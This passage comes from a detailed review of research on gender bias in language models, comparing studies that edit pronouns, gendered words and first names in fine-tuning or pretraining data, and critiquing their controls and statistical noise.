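They also tested a change that has nothing to do with gender. Dropout means randomly switching off parts of a network during training, usually to stop it memorising its data. They took the public models and trained them further on unedited Wikipedia text with more dropout than before. These are the DisCo scores:

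| Model and test | Public model | Gendered words swapped | More dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large, nouns | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| BERT Large, names | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| ALBERT Large, nouns | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| ALBERT Large, names | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

In BERT, swapping gendered words removed 90% of the score for nouns and 9% of the score for names. Dev and Phillips found a similar result in static embeddings, where swapping gendered words nearly equalised "he" and "she" but did not reduce the bias attached to names.

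ALBERT is less informative. Its score for nouns was already zero, so the swap could not improve it. Its score for names rose by 0.6, but that alone is not enough to show that the edit caused harm, because extra dropout raised the same score by 0.8.

 No DisCo score comes with an estimate of how much it would vary between training runs.

The other tests in the study fit the result for BERT. In one, the model rated how similar "A nurse is walking" is to "A man is walking" and to "A woman is walking". In the public BERT Large, the difference between the two ratings correlated at 0.56 with the share of women in each job, compared with 0.06 after the swap. A test of coreference resolution, which uses pronouns, improved from 0.37 to 0.25. But on real biographies, which contain names as well as gendered words, the measured link between gender and errors did not improve (0.29 before and 0.32 after).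 Webster and colleagues warn that the biographies have noisy labels. They also noticed that the swap helped most on tests built from the gendered words it had edited.

Extra dropout cut BERT's DisCo score for names from 3.4 to 0.7 without changing the text, a much larger drop than swapping gendered words produced. The model's coreference accuracy also fell, from 0.93 to 0.88, so it may have become worse at linking words in general. A lower DisCo score after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit removed gender information, unless a control model received the same training without the edit.

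### From names beginning A–M to the rest of the alphabet

No word list covers every gendered cue, so Webster and colleagues tested whether editing some names would affect others. They took the public, case-sensitive version of BERT Large and trained it for another 100,000 steps on Wikipedia text and an edited copy of that text. The edit replaced only names beginning with A to M. They compared three versions of the edit, in which the replacement had the same gender as the original name, the opposite gender, or a random gender.

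| DisCo test | Public model | Same gender | Opposite gender | Random gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names A–M | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Names N–Z | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Gendered nouns | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

With random replacements, the score fell for names N–Z and for nouns, although the edit changed neither. Webster and colleagues suggest that the edit removes associations between a sentence's context and "some *concept* of gender rather than individual tokens". If they are right, editing a short list of words could also reduce gender associations for words that aren't on the list.

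The same-gender version serves as a placebo for checking this reading. Replacing Mary with Jennifer, for example, is the same kind of edit to the same text, but it doesn't change the balance of men and women in each context. This version still lowered the A–M score by 1.4 points, slightly more than the opposite-gender version did. That fall can't have come from a change in how often each gender appeared with each subject or activity.

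Extra training could have caused this, since the study has no comparison model trained for another 100,000 steps on unedited text. Shuffling names may also have made the model rely less on them. If any woman's name can appear in a sentence about nursing, the particular name is less useful for predicting the rest of the sentence, and the model may produce the same common subjects for every name.

Opposite-gender replacements produced almost the same scores as the placebo, with differences of +0.1 for names A–M, −0.3 for names N–Z and zero for nouns. Random replacements did better, with scores 1.3, 0.6 and 0.5 points lower than the placebo's. These are the best evidence in the study that an edit's effect can spread to other cues. But the placebo moved the scores for N–Z and nouns by 0.1 and 0.2, and each number seems to come from a single training run, so differences of about half a point may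 not be reliable.

### Does the edit remove a concept of gender?

The order of the results is hard to explain if the edit works by balancing the genders. Suppose "nurse" appears in 90 sentences with a woman's name and 10 with a man's. The original text and its edited copy together would have these counts:

| Replacement | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|
| Same gender | 180 | 20 |
| Opposite gender | 100 | 100 |
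| Random gender | 140 | 60 |

Replacing names with opposite-gender ones reduced bias no more than the placebo did, even on the names it edited, while random replacement did much better than either. The opposite-gender version should have reduced bias the most, because it balances the counts exactly, whereas random replacement leaves women's names more than twice as common. Removing a concept of gender doesn't explain this result. The way the program drew the random names may explain it, or the difference may be partly luck.

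The experiment on gendered words also counts against this reading. If names and nouns got their stereotypes from one shared concept, removing it through nouns and pronouns should have lowered the score for names by much more than 0.3. Perhaps the concept is only partly shared, and names also have associations of their own. Changing one cue could then partly affect the other while leaving most of each name's associations in place.

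More recent work shows how closely models associate names with pronouns, but it doesn't settle the question. Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, used sentences such as "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could", where only the name indicates whether the missing word is "she" or "he". For each sentence, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the model's weights to make the correct pronoun more likely. They then trained a small network to compress that gradient into a single number.

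The number separated female from male examples almost perfectly. Its correlation with gender was at least 0.91 in all seven models, including two 3-billion-parameter Llama models. Every gradient came from predicting "he" or "she", so the number may have tracked those two words rather than a single gender feature. The evidence for a shared concept would be stronger if the number also separated sentences where the missing word was a name.

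Drechsel and Herbold also used the network to edit the models' weights directly. They ranked methods on two bias tests, where 1 is best. This edit alone scored 0.46, CDA scored 0.44 (excluding the Llama models), and the unmodified models scored 0.17. The ranking doesn't separate bias triggered by names from bias triggered by pronouns, and no method removed bias on every test.

### Fine-tuning on a few neutralised examples

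Most studies fine-tune an existing model, training it a little further on a small dataset, instead of training one from scratch. Thakur and colleagues tried this with as few as ten examples. They picked the passages in which BERT's predictions for male and female words differed most, replaced the gendered words, and trained the model to predict the replacements. The examples were long enough that ten from Wikipedia contained an average of 191 gendered words.

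They used two tests. StereoSet records how often a model prefers a stereotyped word to an anti-stereotyped one. CrowS-Pairs compares nearly identical sentences, such as one claiming that women can't drive and one claiming that men can. A score of 50 on either test means no overall preference. StereoSet also records how often the model prefers a meaningful word to a meaningless one, and a higher score on this measure is better.

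| Fine-tuning | StereoSet bias | CrowS-Pairs bias | Meaningful words preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 57.3 | 84.2% |
| Neutral words, 10 examples | 60.3 | 55.5 | 84.0% |
| Neutral words, 100 examples | 60.8 | 56.5 | 83.6% |
| Phrases with both genders, 10 examples | 59.4 | 54.6 | 80.3% |
| Phrases with both genders, 100 examples | 58.0 | 54.5 | 78.7% |

Replacing gendered words with neutral ones such as "they" did not lower the StereoSet score. Replacing them with phrases such as "she and he" lowered it by 2.2 points with 100 examples, but the model also became worse at choosing meaningful words. Even this improvement is uncertain, because an appendix gives a score of 59.4 (standard deviation 1.7 over three runs) for what seems to be the same edit on 100 Wikipedia examples. That would be an improvement of only 0.9 points.

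Replacing every gendered word with "person" brought the CrowS-Pairs score closest to 50, at 50.6, when the examples came from StereoSet. That model's perplexity was exactly 1.0, the lowest possible value, in every run. It had probably learned to predict "person" wherever a gendered word was missing, which a model can do while still associating Mary with nursing.

Thakur and colleagues sorted the gendered terms into names and other words, and varied the replacements for each. But they edited both kinds in every version they report, so their results can't show whether editing one kind changes the model's associations with the other. They also trained the model to predict only the gendered words from the rest of the sentence. DisCo tests predictions in the other direction, from the person to the subject or activity, which this training did not directly teach.

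### Separate datasets for pronouns and names

*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* came closer to testing transfer. It built three datasets of news sentences that mentioned occupations, one for "he" and "she", one for "his" and "her", and one for 29 pairs of male and female names. Each had more than 6,000 sentences, half of them gender-swapped copies. It then trained separate copies of each model on each dataset for 200 passes, with five random seeds.

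The bias score, MALoR, compares the model's probabilities for male and female words:

MALoR = (1/60) Σ_j | (1/51) Σ_i log₂ [ P(male)_ij / P(female)_ij ] |

Here i is one of the 51 sentence frames and j is one of the 60 occupations. A score of 0 means that neither gender is favoured for any occupation, and a score of 1 means that one gender is typically twice as likely as the other. The scores for BERT-base were:

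| Training data | "He" and "she" | "His" and "her" | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1.27 | 2.51 | 1.37 |
| "He" and "she" swapped | 0.08 | Not reported | Not reported |
| "His" and "her" swapped | Not reported | 0.36 | Not reported |
| Names swapped | Not reported | Not reported | 0.44 |

For "he" and "she", the typical ratio fell from about 2.4 to 1 to less than 1.1 to 1. BERT-large improved by similar amounts, and its figure for names fell from 1.82 to 0.11.

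Such a fall is almost guaranteed by the training data. Every sentence appears once with "he" and once with "she", so when the pronoun is hidden, both answers are right equally often. If p is the probability the model gives to "he" and the rest goes to "she", its average loss is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is ½, which makes the log ratio zero. The training sentences also mentioned the same 60 occupations as the test, so the model could learn to give "he" and "she" equal probability near these words without changing what it predicts about Mary.

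Filling in the table's empty cells would show whether that happened. The most useful missing result is the names score for the model trained with the "he" and "she" edit, because that edit left names alone. Getting it would only require running an existing test on an existing model. A fall from 1.37 to about 0.1 would be strong evidence that the edit's effect extends to names, provided that training on unedited news did not produce the same fall.

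The names dataset is less suitable for a test in the other direction, because its edit changed pronouns too. In one pair of sentences, "She" and "Cynthia" became "He" and "Timothy". If a model trained on this dataset also gave more balanced predictions for "he" and "she", the cause could be the swapped pronouns rather than the swapped names.

### Newer models

*From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'* fine-tuned three models on text with neutral nouns and singular "they" but left people's names in place, so the edit suits a test of transfer to names. After three passes through the text, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 60.2 to 49.0 for RoBERTa, from 56.9 to 54.2 for GPT-2 and from 55.7 to 51.9 for Phi-1.5, a small model from 2023. However, the study did not test names separately or fine-tune a model on the unedited text.

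*Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) retested the GPT-2 models from that study. The models had become so likely to use singular "they" that they often favored it even when an earlier word made the person's gender clear. But after a gender-neutral word, the models were still most likely to refer back to the person with masculine words.

Görge and colleagues showed why the missing control, fine-tuning on unedited text, matters. They fine-tuned three newer models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on unedited, neutralised and gender-swapped versions of a corpus. On RedditBias, a test made from Reddit sentences in which the ideal score is 0, Llama 3.1 8B improved from −4.75 to −1.16 after training on the unedited text. Training on the swapped versions improved the score slightly less, to −1.41 and −1.55. If the swapped versions had been compared only with the original model, the swaps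 would have appeared to cause an improvement that unedited text produced just as well.

A simpler test did respond to the swaps. Görge and colleagues had the models complete sentences such as "The nurse is a ..." and counted the gendered words in the answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, their scores correspond to these shares:

| Fine-tuning text | Female words, for stereotypically female jobs | Male words, for stereotypically male jobs |
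|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 79% |
| Unedited | 60% | 80% |
| Neutralised | 55% | 77% |
| Swapped, basic method | 85% | 36% |
| Swapped, with checks by a language model | 74% | 53% |

Neutralised text changed the answers by only 3 to 5 percentage points compared with unedited text. Swapping changed them much more, but it made female words more common for both kinds of job, which strengthened the stereotype of the female nurse. The swaps only replaced male words with female ones, which would explain the increase in female words. The swapped versions also left out strongly stereotyped sentences, so swapping may not account for the whole difference.

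The word lists used for both the edits and the scoring excluded names. The experiment therefore shows that editing gendered words can change which gendered words a current model produces, but it did not test what the model associates with Mary or John.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have filled this gap by editing only gendered words or only names in a current model's training text and then measuring the bias attached to the other. Parihar and colleagues fine-tuned five models, including Llama 3.2 1B, on text with swapped gendered words. They measured bias with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs but did not test names separately. Nadkarni and colleagues swapped pronouns during pretraining, but their test, WinoBias, contains no first names.

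## Can rewriting pretraining data show what causes bias in a large language model?

Rewriting pretraining data can show that a cue contributes to a model's bias, and two studies have done this for pronouns. Both changed pronouns in the data partway through the training of openly published models, and bias scores fell. Neither study changed first names or edited the data for more than 21% of a model's training, so they don't show how much of the bias comes from pronouns.

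Fine-tuning experiments start from a finished model, so they mostly test whether new text can change an existing bias. Editing the pretraining text is closer to testing where the bias came from, at least if the edit happens early enough.

### Repeating part of the training

The method has four steps:

1. Load a checkpoint together with its optimiser state, the running averages of recent gradients that help to set the size of each update.
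2. Edit the text that the model originally saw next.
3. Resume training on the edited text, in the original order and with the original learning rates.
4. Compare the result with the model that saw the unedited text, at the same point in training.

If training resumed from a checkpoint without the optimiser state, the first updates would differ from the original ones even on identical text. Bias also changes during ordinary training. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* found that Pythia 6.9B became more accurate and confident at predicting "male" than "female" as training went on. Comparing an edited model with the checkpoint it started from would mix that trend with the effect of the edit.

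Few models can be used this way, because the experimenter needs the training text, its exact order and the saved checkpoints as well as the weights. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the Pythia models for this kind of research. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 public checkpoints for each model and a tool that rebuilds every batch of training text.

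Repeating part of the training also takes much less compute than starting again. Pythia 1.4B took 7,120 GPU-hours to train, so repeating the last 7% would take about 500. A factorial design with four versions of the text and five of these partial runs for each would need about 10,000 GPU-hours, compared with 142,000 for 20 complete training runs.

### Pythia: feminine pronouns late in training

Biderman and colleagues replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 21 billion tokens of training (7% of the total) for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also edited the last 63 billion tokens (21%) in a separate run. They changed most pronouns, according to the paper's introduction, but replaced all the masculine ones, according to the description of the smallest edited model, *pythia intervention 70m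 deduped* on Hugging Face.

The edit changes "he" to "she" but leaves "she" unchanged, so nurses and carpenters both end up with feminine pronouns.

To measure bias, Biderman and colleagues adapted WinoBias. They showed the model a sentence, such as one about a mover greeting a librarian, and asked whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The score is the share of questions on which the model chose the stereotyped pronoun, so 0.5 means no bias. They also used the gender questions in CrowS-Pairs.

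The paper presents the results as graphs without giving the values. Scores on both WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs fell in all five comparisons. On WinoBias, the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring anti-stereotyped ones. On CrowS-Pairs, the larger models improved most, though they also started with more bias. The models remained about as good at predicting the last word of a passage, so the edit did little general damage.

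Biderman and colleagues describe no repeat runs, but the agreement between models makes chance a less likely explanation. If the edit had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all five would fall about 3% of the time. The true figure is somewhat higher because two of the comparisons share the same unedited model.

### A lower score can come from saying "her" more often

The WinoBias result is hard to interpret because the edit removed one of the two possible answers from the text. A model that has seen no "him" for 21 billion tokens may answer "her" more often for every occupation. Let p_F be the share of "her" answers for female-stereotyped jobs and p_M the share for male-stereotyped jobs. If there are equal numbers of both, then

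score = ½ + ½(p_F − p_M)

Suppose a model starts with p_F = 0.70 and p_M = 0.30, which gives a score of 0.70. If the model then shifts towards "her" for every job, these shares might rise to 0.95 and 0.75, and the score would fall to 0.60. A model that always answered "her" would score exactly 0.5, so it would count as unbiased even if it still gave "her" a higher probability for nurses than for carpenters.

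A score below 0.5 requires more "her" answers for carpenters than for nurses, so a general shift towards "her" can't explain it. The edit doesn't obviously explain it either, because making the pronouns of nurses and carpenters alike should make the answers for the two jobs more similar, rather than reverse the stereotype. The anti-stereotyped result for the largest model could be a real overcorrection, or it could come from an uneven number of male and female questions, or from noise. Reporting p_F and p_M separately would narrow down the explanation.

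The CrowS-Pairs result does not depend on a choice between "him" and "her", but the test is noisy. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for many checkpoints of Pythia 1B, a size that Biderman and colleagues did not edit. Between steps 32,000 and 109,000 of ordinary training, the model's score on the gender questions moved between 55.9% and 62.8%, with no clear trend. Before any training, it scored 57.8%, which is within that range. A fall of two or three points in a single model would therefore mean little. Biderman and colleagues also left open whether the fluctuations they saw were real changes in bias or a fault of the test.

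### OLMo 2: pronouns in documents about certain jobs

Nadkarni and colleagues made a more targeted edit much earlier in training. They worked in three stages, using OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

To find occupations on which the model was biased, the researchers first tested it on 783 pairs of WinoBias sentences. They kept the pairs where the model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't.

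Next, they searched the upcoming stretch of training text for documents that mentioned those occupations. In those documents, they changed every pronoun that fitted the stereotype to the other gender. For example, "he" became "she" throughout any document that mentioned a selected male-stereotyped job. A grammar parser determined whether "his" should become "her", as in "his book", or "hers", as in "the book was his".

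Finally, they retrained the model on the edited stretch, which was steps 5,500 to 6,000 for the smaller model and steps 2,000 to 2,150 for the larger one. They ran separate experiments for male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped jobs:

| Model and type of job | Sentence pairs tested | Documents edited | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, male-stereotyped | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1B, female-stereotyped | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
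| 7B, male-stereotyped | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7B, female-stereotyped | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The accuracy gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences shrank in all four experiments. It shrank more in the 1B model, which was more biased to start with. As with Pythia, the paper shows the effect sizes only in a graph.

A general shift towards one pronoun is less likely to distort this test, because the pronoun is already in the sentence and the model chooses between two occupations. Making "she" more common everywhere would not by itself favour either one. The result is therefore better evidence than the Pythia study that pronouns near an occupation affect its gender association.

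Nadkarni and colleagues "do not expect or claim" that they have found the only cause. Their edit, like the Pythia edit, reverses a cue instead of removing it, so it should have a larger effect than neutralising the pronouns would.

### Identical runs give different results

Exact repeats of OLMo 2 training give different results, which Nadkarni and colleagues attribute to the way many GPUs share the work. They therefore ran the training three times on each edited version of the text and three times on the unedited text, and plotted the mean and standard deviation.

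The paper reports the size of this noise for another experiment, which used multiple-choice questions about science and other subjects. When training was repeated on unedited text, accuracy on the selected questions had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points for the 1B model and 2.5 to 4.9 points for the 7B model. The noise in the gender experiment could be larger for the 7B model, which had only 18 female-stereotyped pairs, so a different answer to one sentence would change the bias score by 5.6 points.

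Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the noise. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed value.

Another problem is that Nadkarni and colleagues selected only pairs on which the model had already shown bias, getting the stereotyped sentence right and the anti-stereotyped one wrong. The gap on those pairs was therefore 100 points at selection. Some of those answers must have been close calls that could go the other way in a second run.

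The multiple-choice experiment shows how large this effect can be. Nadkarni and colleagues selected questions that the model had learned to answer correctly by the end of the stretch. When they repeated the stretch without the edit, the new models answered only 78% to 90% of them correctly. A gap of 100 points would probably also shrink without an edit. The effect of the pronoun swap is therefore the difference between the edited and unedited reruns, not the fall from 100%.

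Some of the selected pairs may not reflect bias at all. The 1B model had 173 selected pairs across the two kinds of job. A model that answered at random would produce about 196, because it would get the stereotypical sentence right and the anti-stereotypical one wrong in a quarter of the 783 pairs. Real models usually give the same answer to both versions of a sentence, so the 173 pairs could still reflect real bias. Counting the pairs with the opposite pattern would show how many to expect by chance.

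Repeated runs from one checkpoint also test only that copy of the model. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained nine more copies of each of five Pythia sizes, up to 410 million parameters, with different starting weights and a different order of text. Scores on gender-bias tests varied widely between copies, which the researchers suspect is due to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. Either way, an edit that works on one copy might appear to do less on another.

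### Less bias or less understanding?

The gap on the selected pairs can shrink for three reasons. After the edit, the model might choose the right person whatever the pronoun's gender, the wrong person whatever the gender, or a person at random. All three would reduce the gap to zero, but a developer would want only the first. Average accuracy on the pairs would distinguish them, since it starts at 50% and would rise to 100% in the first case, fall to 0% in the second, and stay at 50% in the third.

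The models may well have been guessing, because they were so early in training. Yahia and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B on WinoGrande, which asks which of two people or things a sentence refers to, where guessing would score about 50%. The model scored 51.7% at step 5,000 and 52.3% at step 6,000, compared with 65.7% at the end of pretraining. At the stage when Nadkarni and colleagues edited its training text, a model of this kind could barely work out whom a sentence was about. Its WinoBias answers probably depended mostly on which occupation went with which pronoun. That makes them a reasonable measure of association, but a poor guide to how a fully trained model would answer.

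The edit could also have made the models worse at tracking whom pronouns refer to, since it put "she" in passages that were plainly about a man. Nadkarni and colleagues describe no control for the gender experiment like the untargeted facts in their other experiment. Sentence pairs on which the model was already unbiased would be a good control, because an edit that overcorrected would create a bias there.

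### When does the bias form?

The two studies edited data at opposite ends of training, which affects what they can show. Yahia and colleagues found that bias rose fastest at the start of pretraining and then levelled off. For OLMo 2 1B, the score on the gender questions in CrowS-Pairs was 56.9% before training, 62.8% at step 20,000 and 64.7% at the end, after 1.9 million steps. About three quarters of the rise came in the first 1% of training, though single scores on this test are noisy.

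The Pythia models also learned some gender associations early. Van der Wal and colleagues found that they shifted suddenly towards male words between training steps 100 and 1,000, out of 143,000. The models began to learn grammatical gender agreement at about the same time.

The Pythia edit therefore came long after much of the bias had probably formed. Biderman and colleagues used versions of Pythia that went through a 207-billion-token corpus about one and a half times. Both edits fell within the second pass, so the models had already been trained on the same documents with their original pronouns. By then, the learning rate had fallen to about 11% of its peak for the shorter edit and 19% for the longer one, so each update was small. The result shows that text used late in training can change an established association, but it doesn't show that pronouns created the association. The earlier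 experiment with Olmo 3 illustrates the difference, since giving the word "okay" a new use overwrote an association that removing the word had left intact.

Nadkarni and colleagues intervened while the bias was still forming, which is better for finding its source. But they trained on edited text for only 500 steps, less than 0.03% of the full pretraining of OLMo 2 1B. The model had already been trained on unedited text for 5,500 steps, which could account for any bias that remained. They also measured the effect immediately afterwards, and a further 1.9 million steps on ordinary text might well have restored the bias. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to a fully trained model.

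Training from scratch on a different corpus avoids this problem but changes much more than one cue. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of text. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both bias tests. But removing Reddit removes names, pronouns, topics and a writing style together, so researchers can use the comparison to identify a source of biased text but not which cue is responsible.

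Yahia and colleagues also found that, from training step 2,000 onwards, both OLMo 2 and Pythia preferred stereotypes whose words often occur together in the training text. This fits the idea that bias comes from co-occurrence, but it is only a correlation, and it doesn't separate the effect of pronouns from that of names.

### Pronouns that refer to someone else

Nadkarni and colleagues matched whole documents and edited the pronouns throughout, without checking whom each one referred to. Suppose a long article about a female politician mentions that she once thanked a nurse. Because the article contains "nurse", the edit changes every "she" to "he", even though almost none of those pronouns refer to the nurse.

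The experiment therefore tests the effect of pronouns anywhere in documents that mention a job, not just pronouns for people who do that job. This is reasonable to test, since models may learn stereotypes partly from words that occur anywhere in the same document. But if only the pronouns for nurses matter, someone cleaning a corpus would damage the text unnecessarily by also changing a politician's pronouns in a document that mentions nurses.

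Two extra versions of the text could help distinguish between these explanations. One would change only the pronouns that refer to people with the selected jobs, as identified by coreference software. The other would change the same number of pronouns in documents that don't mention those jobs. If the second version reduced the bias just as much, the effect would come from the general balance of pronouns rather than their closeness to an occupation.

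A real cause can also look weak if the search for documents to replace misses important ones. In the multiple-choice experiments, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents that seemed relevant to each question. For one set of science questions, the 1B model's accuracy fell by 41.5 points when they replaced documents found by keyword search, but by only 30.4 points when they replaced documents found by a neural search method.

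### The names stay in the text

Both studies changed pronouns and left names alone, which creates passages like this:

> Mary is a nurse. He works nights.

After the edit, "nurse" appears near "he" but still appears near "Mary". In documents that don't mention a selected job, "Mary" still appears with "she". A model can therefore still connect "nurse" with "she" through the name.

The new passage also slightly weakens the link between "Mary" and women, so part of the fall in bias might come from that, even though the edit changed no names. Gendered nouns such as "mother" and "waitress" stay in the text and could preserve some of the bias.

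The bias left after a pronoun edit can't be attributed to names, because it could also come from gendered nouns, earlier unedited text or documents that the search missed. In the factorial design, the studies have tested the original text and a partial edit of the gendered words, but not the two versions with edited names. WinoBias also could not fully measure the effect of a name edit, because it contains no first names.

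No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have edited only first names while pretraining a large language model. In the closest earlier experiment, Webster and colleagues replaced names beginning with A to M while giving BERT further training. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* edited names and pronouns together during fine-tuning, but few of its news sentences contained both an occupation and one of its 58 names, so it had to create additional examples. A pretraining study that edited names would face the same problem, and would need a much longer list of names or have to match whole documents, as Nadkarni and colleagues did.

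### Estimating an effect without retraining

Retraining a model for every document would be impossible, so some researchers estimate the effect of removing a document instead. Brunet and colleagues did this for GloVe embeddings with influence functions, a method from statistics for calculating how a small change in the data would change a fitted model. Their estimate for the vector of word i is

new w_i ≈ w_i − (1/V) H_i⁻¹ [∇L(new X_i) − ∇L(X_i)]

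Here X_i is the word's row in the co-occurrence table, and V is the number of words in the vocabulary. ∇L is the direction in which the training error for that row increases fastest, and H_i describes how sharply the error curves. If removing a document barely changes the row, the term in square brackets is close to zero and the vector hardly changes.

The calculation is fast because it holds the context vectors fixed, so the program can treat each word separately. To estimate a document's effect on a bias test, the program needs to update only the vectors of the test words that appear in that document.

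Brunet and colleagues checked the estimates by removing sets of documents and retraining. The estimated and actual changes in bias agreed closely, with an r² of at least 0.985. In a small Wikipedia corpus, removing the ten documents with the largest estimated effects cut the bias score by 40%, compared with 4% for ten documents chosen from simple co-occurrence statistics. Removing documents identified with GloVe also lowered the bias score in word2vec, which fell from 1.35 to 0.11 when 10,000 of them, less than 1% of the articles, were removed from the *New York Times* corpus.

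The method finds the articles that most affect the bias score, which may not be the ones the model learned most of its stereotypes from. Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were among the rarest words in the test. A few articles can greatly change the vector of a rare word, and the bias score is an average over a small number of words. These results therefore don't mean that less than 1% of the articles caused nearly all the bias.

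Influence estimates could help separate the effect of names on bias in static embeddings from the effect of pronouns. Brunet and colleagues point out that their formula works for almost any small change to the co-occurrence table, not just the removal of a document. An experimenter could therefore subtract only the counts that involve first names in a set of documents, then do the same for pronouns, and compare the estimated effects. The formula would be less reliable for removing every name in a corpus, because it assumes a small change. Even in the original tests, it underestimated changes large enough to reverse the bias.

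This is harder for large language models, because their parameters can't be treated separately in this way. Researchers have applied influence functions to pretraining text, but only with further approximations. Nadkarni and colleagues cite evidence that these methods are sometimes no better than keyword search at finding the text behind a model's answer, and that they can give high scores to documents that don't contain the relevant information. They suggest using influence estimates to choose which documents to edit. Retraining would still be needed to measure the effect of the edits.

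## How much bias remains in task-trained systems when names and pronouns are removed?

Most of the bias remains in systems that classify biographies by occupation. Deleting names and pronouns left 64% of the gap between men and women in one study and 79% in another. In coreference systems, which work out who a pronoun refers to, masking names in the training text changed the bias only slightly, but adding gender-swapped text as well removed most of it.

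These systems learned a single task from labelled examples, but most started with word vectors or a language model already trained on ordinary text. Editing the labelled examples does not change that earlier training.

### Masking names in coreference training data

Zhao and colleagues found that in OntoNotes, the usual training corpus for coreference systems, over 80% of the people referred to with a gendered pronoun are men. Mentions of men are also more than twice as likely to include a job title as mentions of women. They retrained a neural system with up to three changes: masking names with placeholders, adding a gender-swapped copy of the text, and replacing the system's GloVe vectors with hard-debiased ones.

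The table shows F1 scores on WinoBias. The first three columns of scores are for sentences that require knowledge of the world, and the last is for sentences where grammar is enough. A negative gap means the system did better on anti-stereotypical sentences.

| Training set-up | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Gap | Gap where grammar is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 13.5 |
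| Names masked | 73.5 | 51.2 | 21.3 | 16.1 |
| Names masked, debiased vectors | 67.2 | 59.3 | 7.9 | −0.9 |
| Names masked, swapped copy added | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| All three changes | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 | −2.1 |

Masking names alone lowered one gap by about five points and raised the other by nearly three. (The published gap for masked names is 21.3, but the two scores differ by 22.3, so one of the figures must be wrong.) The rise may reflect a general drop in performance, since the average score on the grammar sentences fell from 82.0 to 78.3. A system that is worse at using grammar may rely more on stereotypes.

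This is only weak evidence that names matter little, because the pronouns were still in the text and the GloVe vectors came from other text with unmasked names. Replacing those vectors cut the gap from 21.3 to 7.9 without any further change to the training text, so much of the bias evidently came through the vectors. The names in the text used to build them may have contributed to that bias.

The four versions with masked names cover every combination of the other two changes. On the sentences that require world knowledge, debiased vectors cut the gap by 13.4 points, the swapped copy cut it by 15.4, and both together cut it by 20.2. The combined cut is 8.6 points smaller than the sum of the separate cuts (28.8), so the interaction is −8.6. Part of the reason is that the gap was only 21.3 points before either change. But the two changes may also remove some of the same bias, if the system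 needs both a vector that marks "nurse" as female and training examples that reward it for using that mark.

The average score on these sentences rose only from 62.7 to 63.4 after the three changes, because the system lost about 12 points on stereotypical sentences and gained about 13 on anti-stereotypical ones. It had stopped using a misleading cue but was no better at interpreting the sentences.

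An older system built on hand-designed features got most of its bias from a different source, a list of how often each noun phrase appears in male and female contexts. With names masked, the system's gap on the world-knowledge sentences was 9.1. Balancing the list reduced the gap to −0.2, while adding the swapped copy to the training text reduced it only to 7.7.

### Swapping without masking

Zhao and colleagues always masked names when they swapped gender, so their results can't show whether names would have preserved the bias after the pronouns were balanced.

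Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, may have tested something close to the missing condition. Dawkins describes the edit as replacing gendered words with their counterparts, without mentioning names. Training a newer coreference system on the original and swapped text cut its WinoBias gap from 29.0 to 8.0, or by 72%, compared with a 78% cut from masking and swapping together in the earlier system. If Dawkins left the names in place, masking them probably adds little once the gendered words are balanced, although the two systems are too different for a close comparison.

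The newer system also used ELMo, an early model that computes a new vector for a word in each context. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined ELMo's training text. Male pronouns outnumbered female ones near stereotypically female jobs, by 81,000 to 36,000. However, the female share was 31% near those jobs, compared with 16% near stereotypically male jobs and 23% in the whole corpus. A model that learns how far each pairing of job and pronoun departs from chance would still link stereotypically female jobs with women.

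A coreference system with ELMo had gaps of 29.6 on the world-knowledge sentences and 7.1 on the others. Gender-swapped training data reduced these to 1.0 and 1.2, although ELMo did not change. Editing at test time worked less well. Averaging ELMo's vectors for each test sentence and its gender-swapped version, and neutralising the static vectors too, still left a gap of 11.1 on the world-knowledge sentences. A system can apparently learn from its task data to ignore a bias that its pretrained vectors still contain.

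### Bias with no name or pronoun in the test

Dawkins also wrote test sentences that, unlike those in WinoBias, have no explicit gender cue at all:

> The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful.

"They" refers to the nurse in the stereotypical version. In the anti-stereotypical version, the nurse likes the doctor, and "they" refers to the doctor. The adjectives are ones that writers apply more often to women, such as "lovely" and "hysterical". A system can therefore show bias only by linking two stereotyped words, so this tests indirect bias.

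The unmodified system chose the right person in 64.2% of stereotypical sentences and 46.8% of anti-stereotypical ones. The test text contained no names or pronouns, so deleting them could not have reduced this 17.4-point gap.

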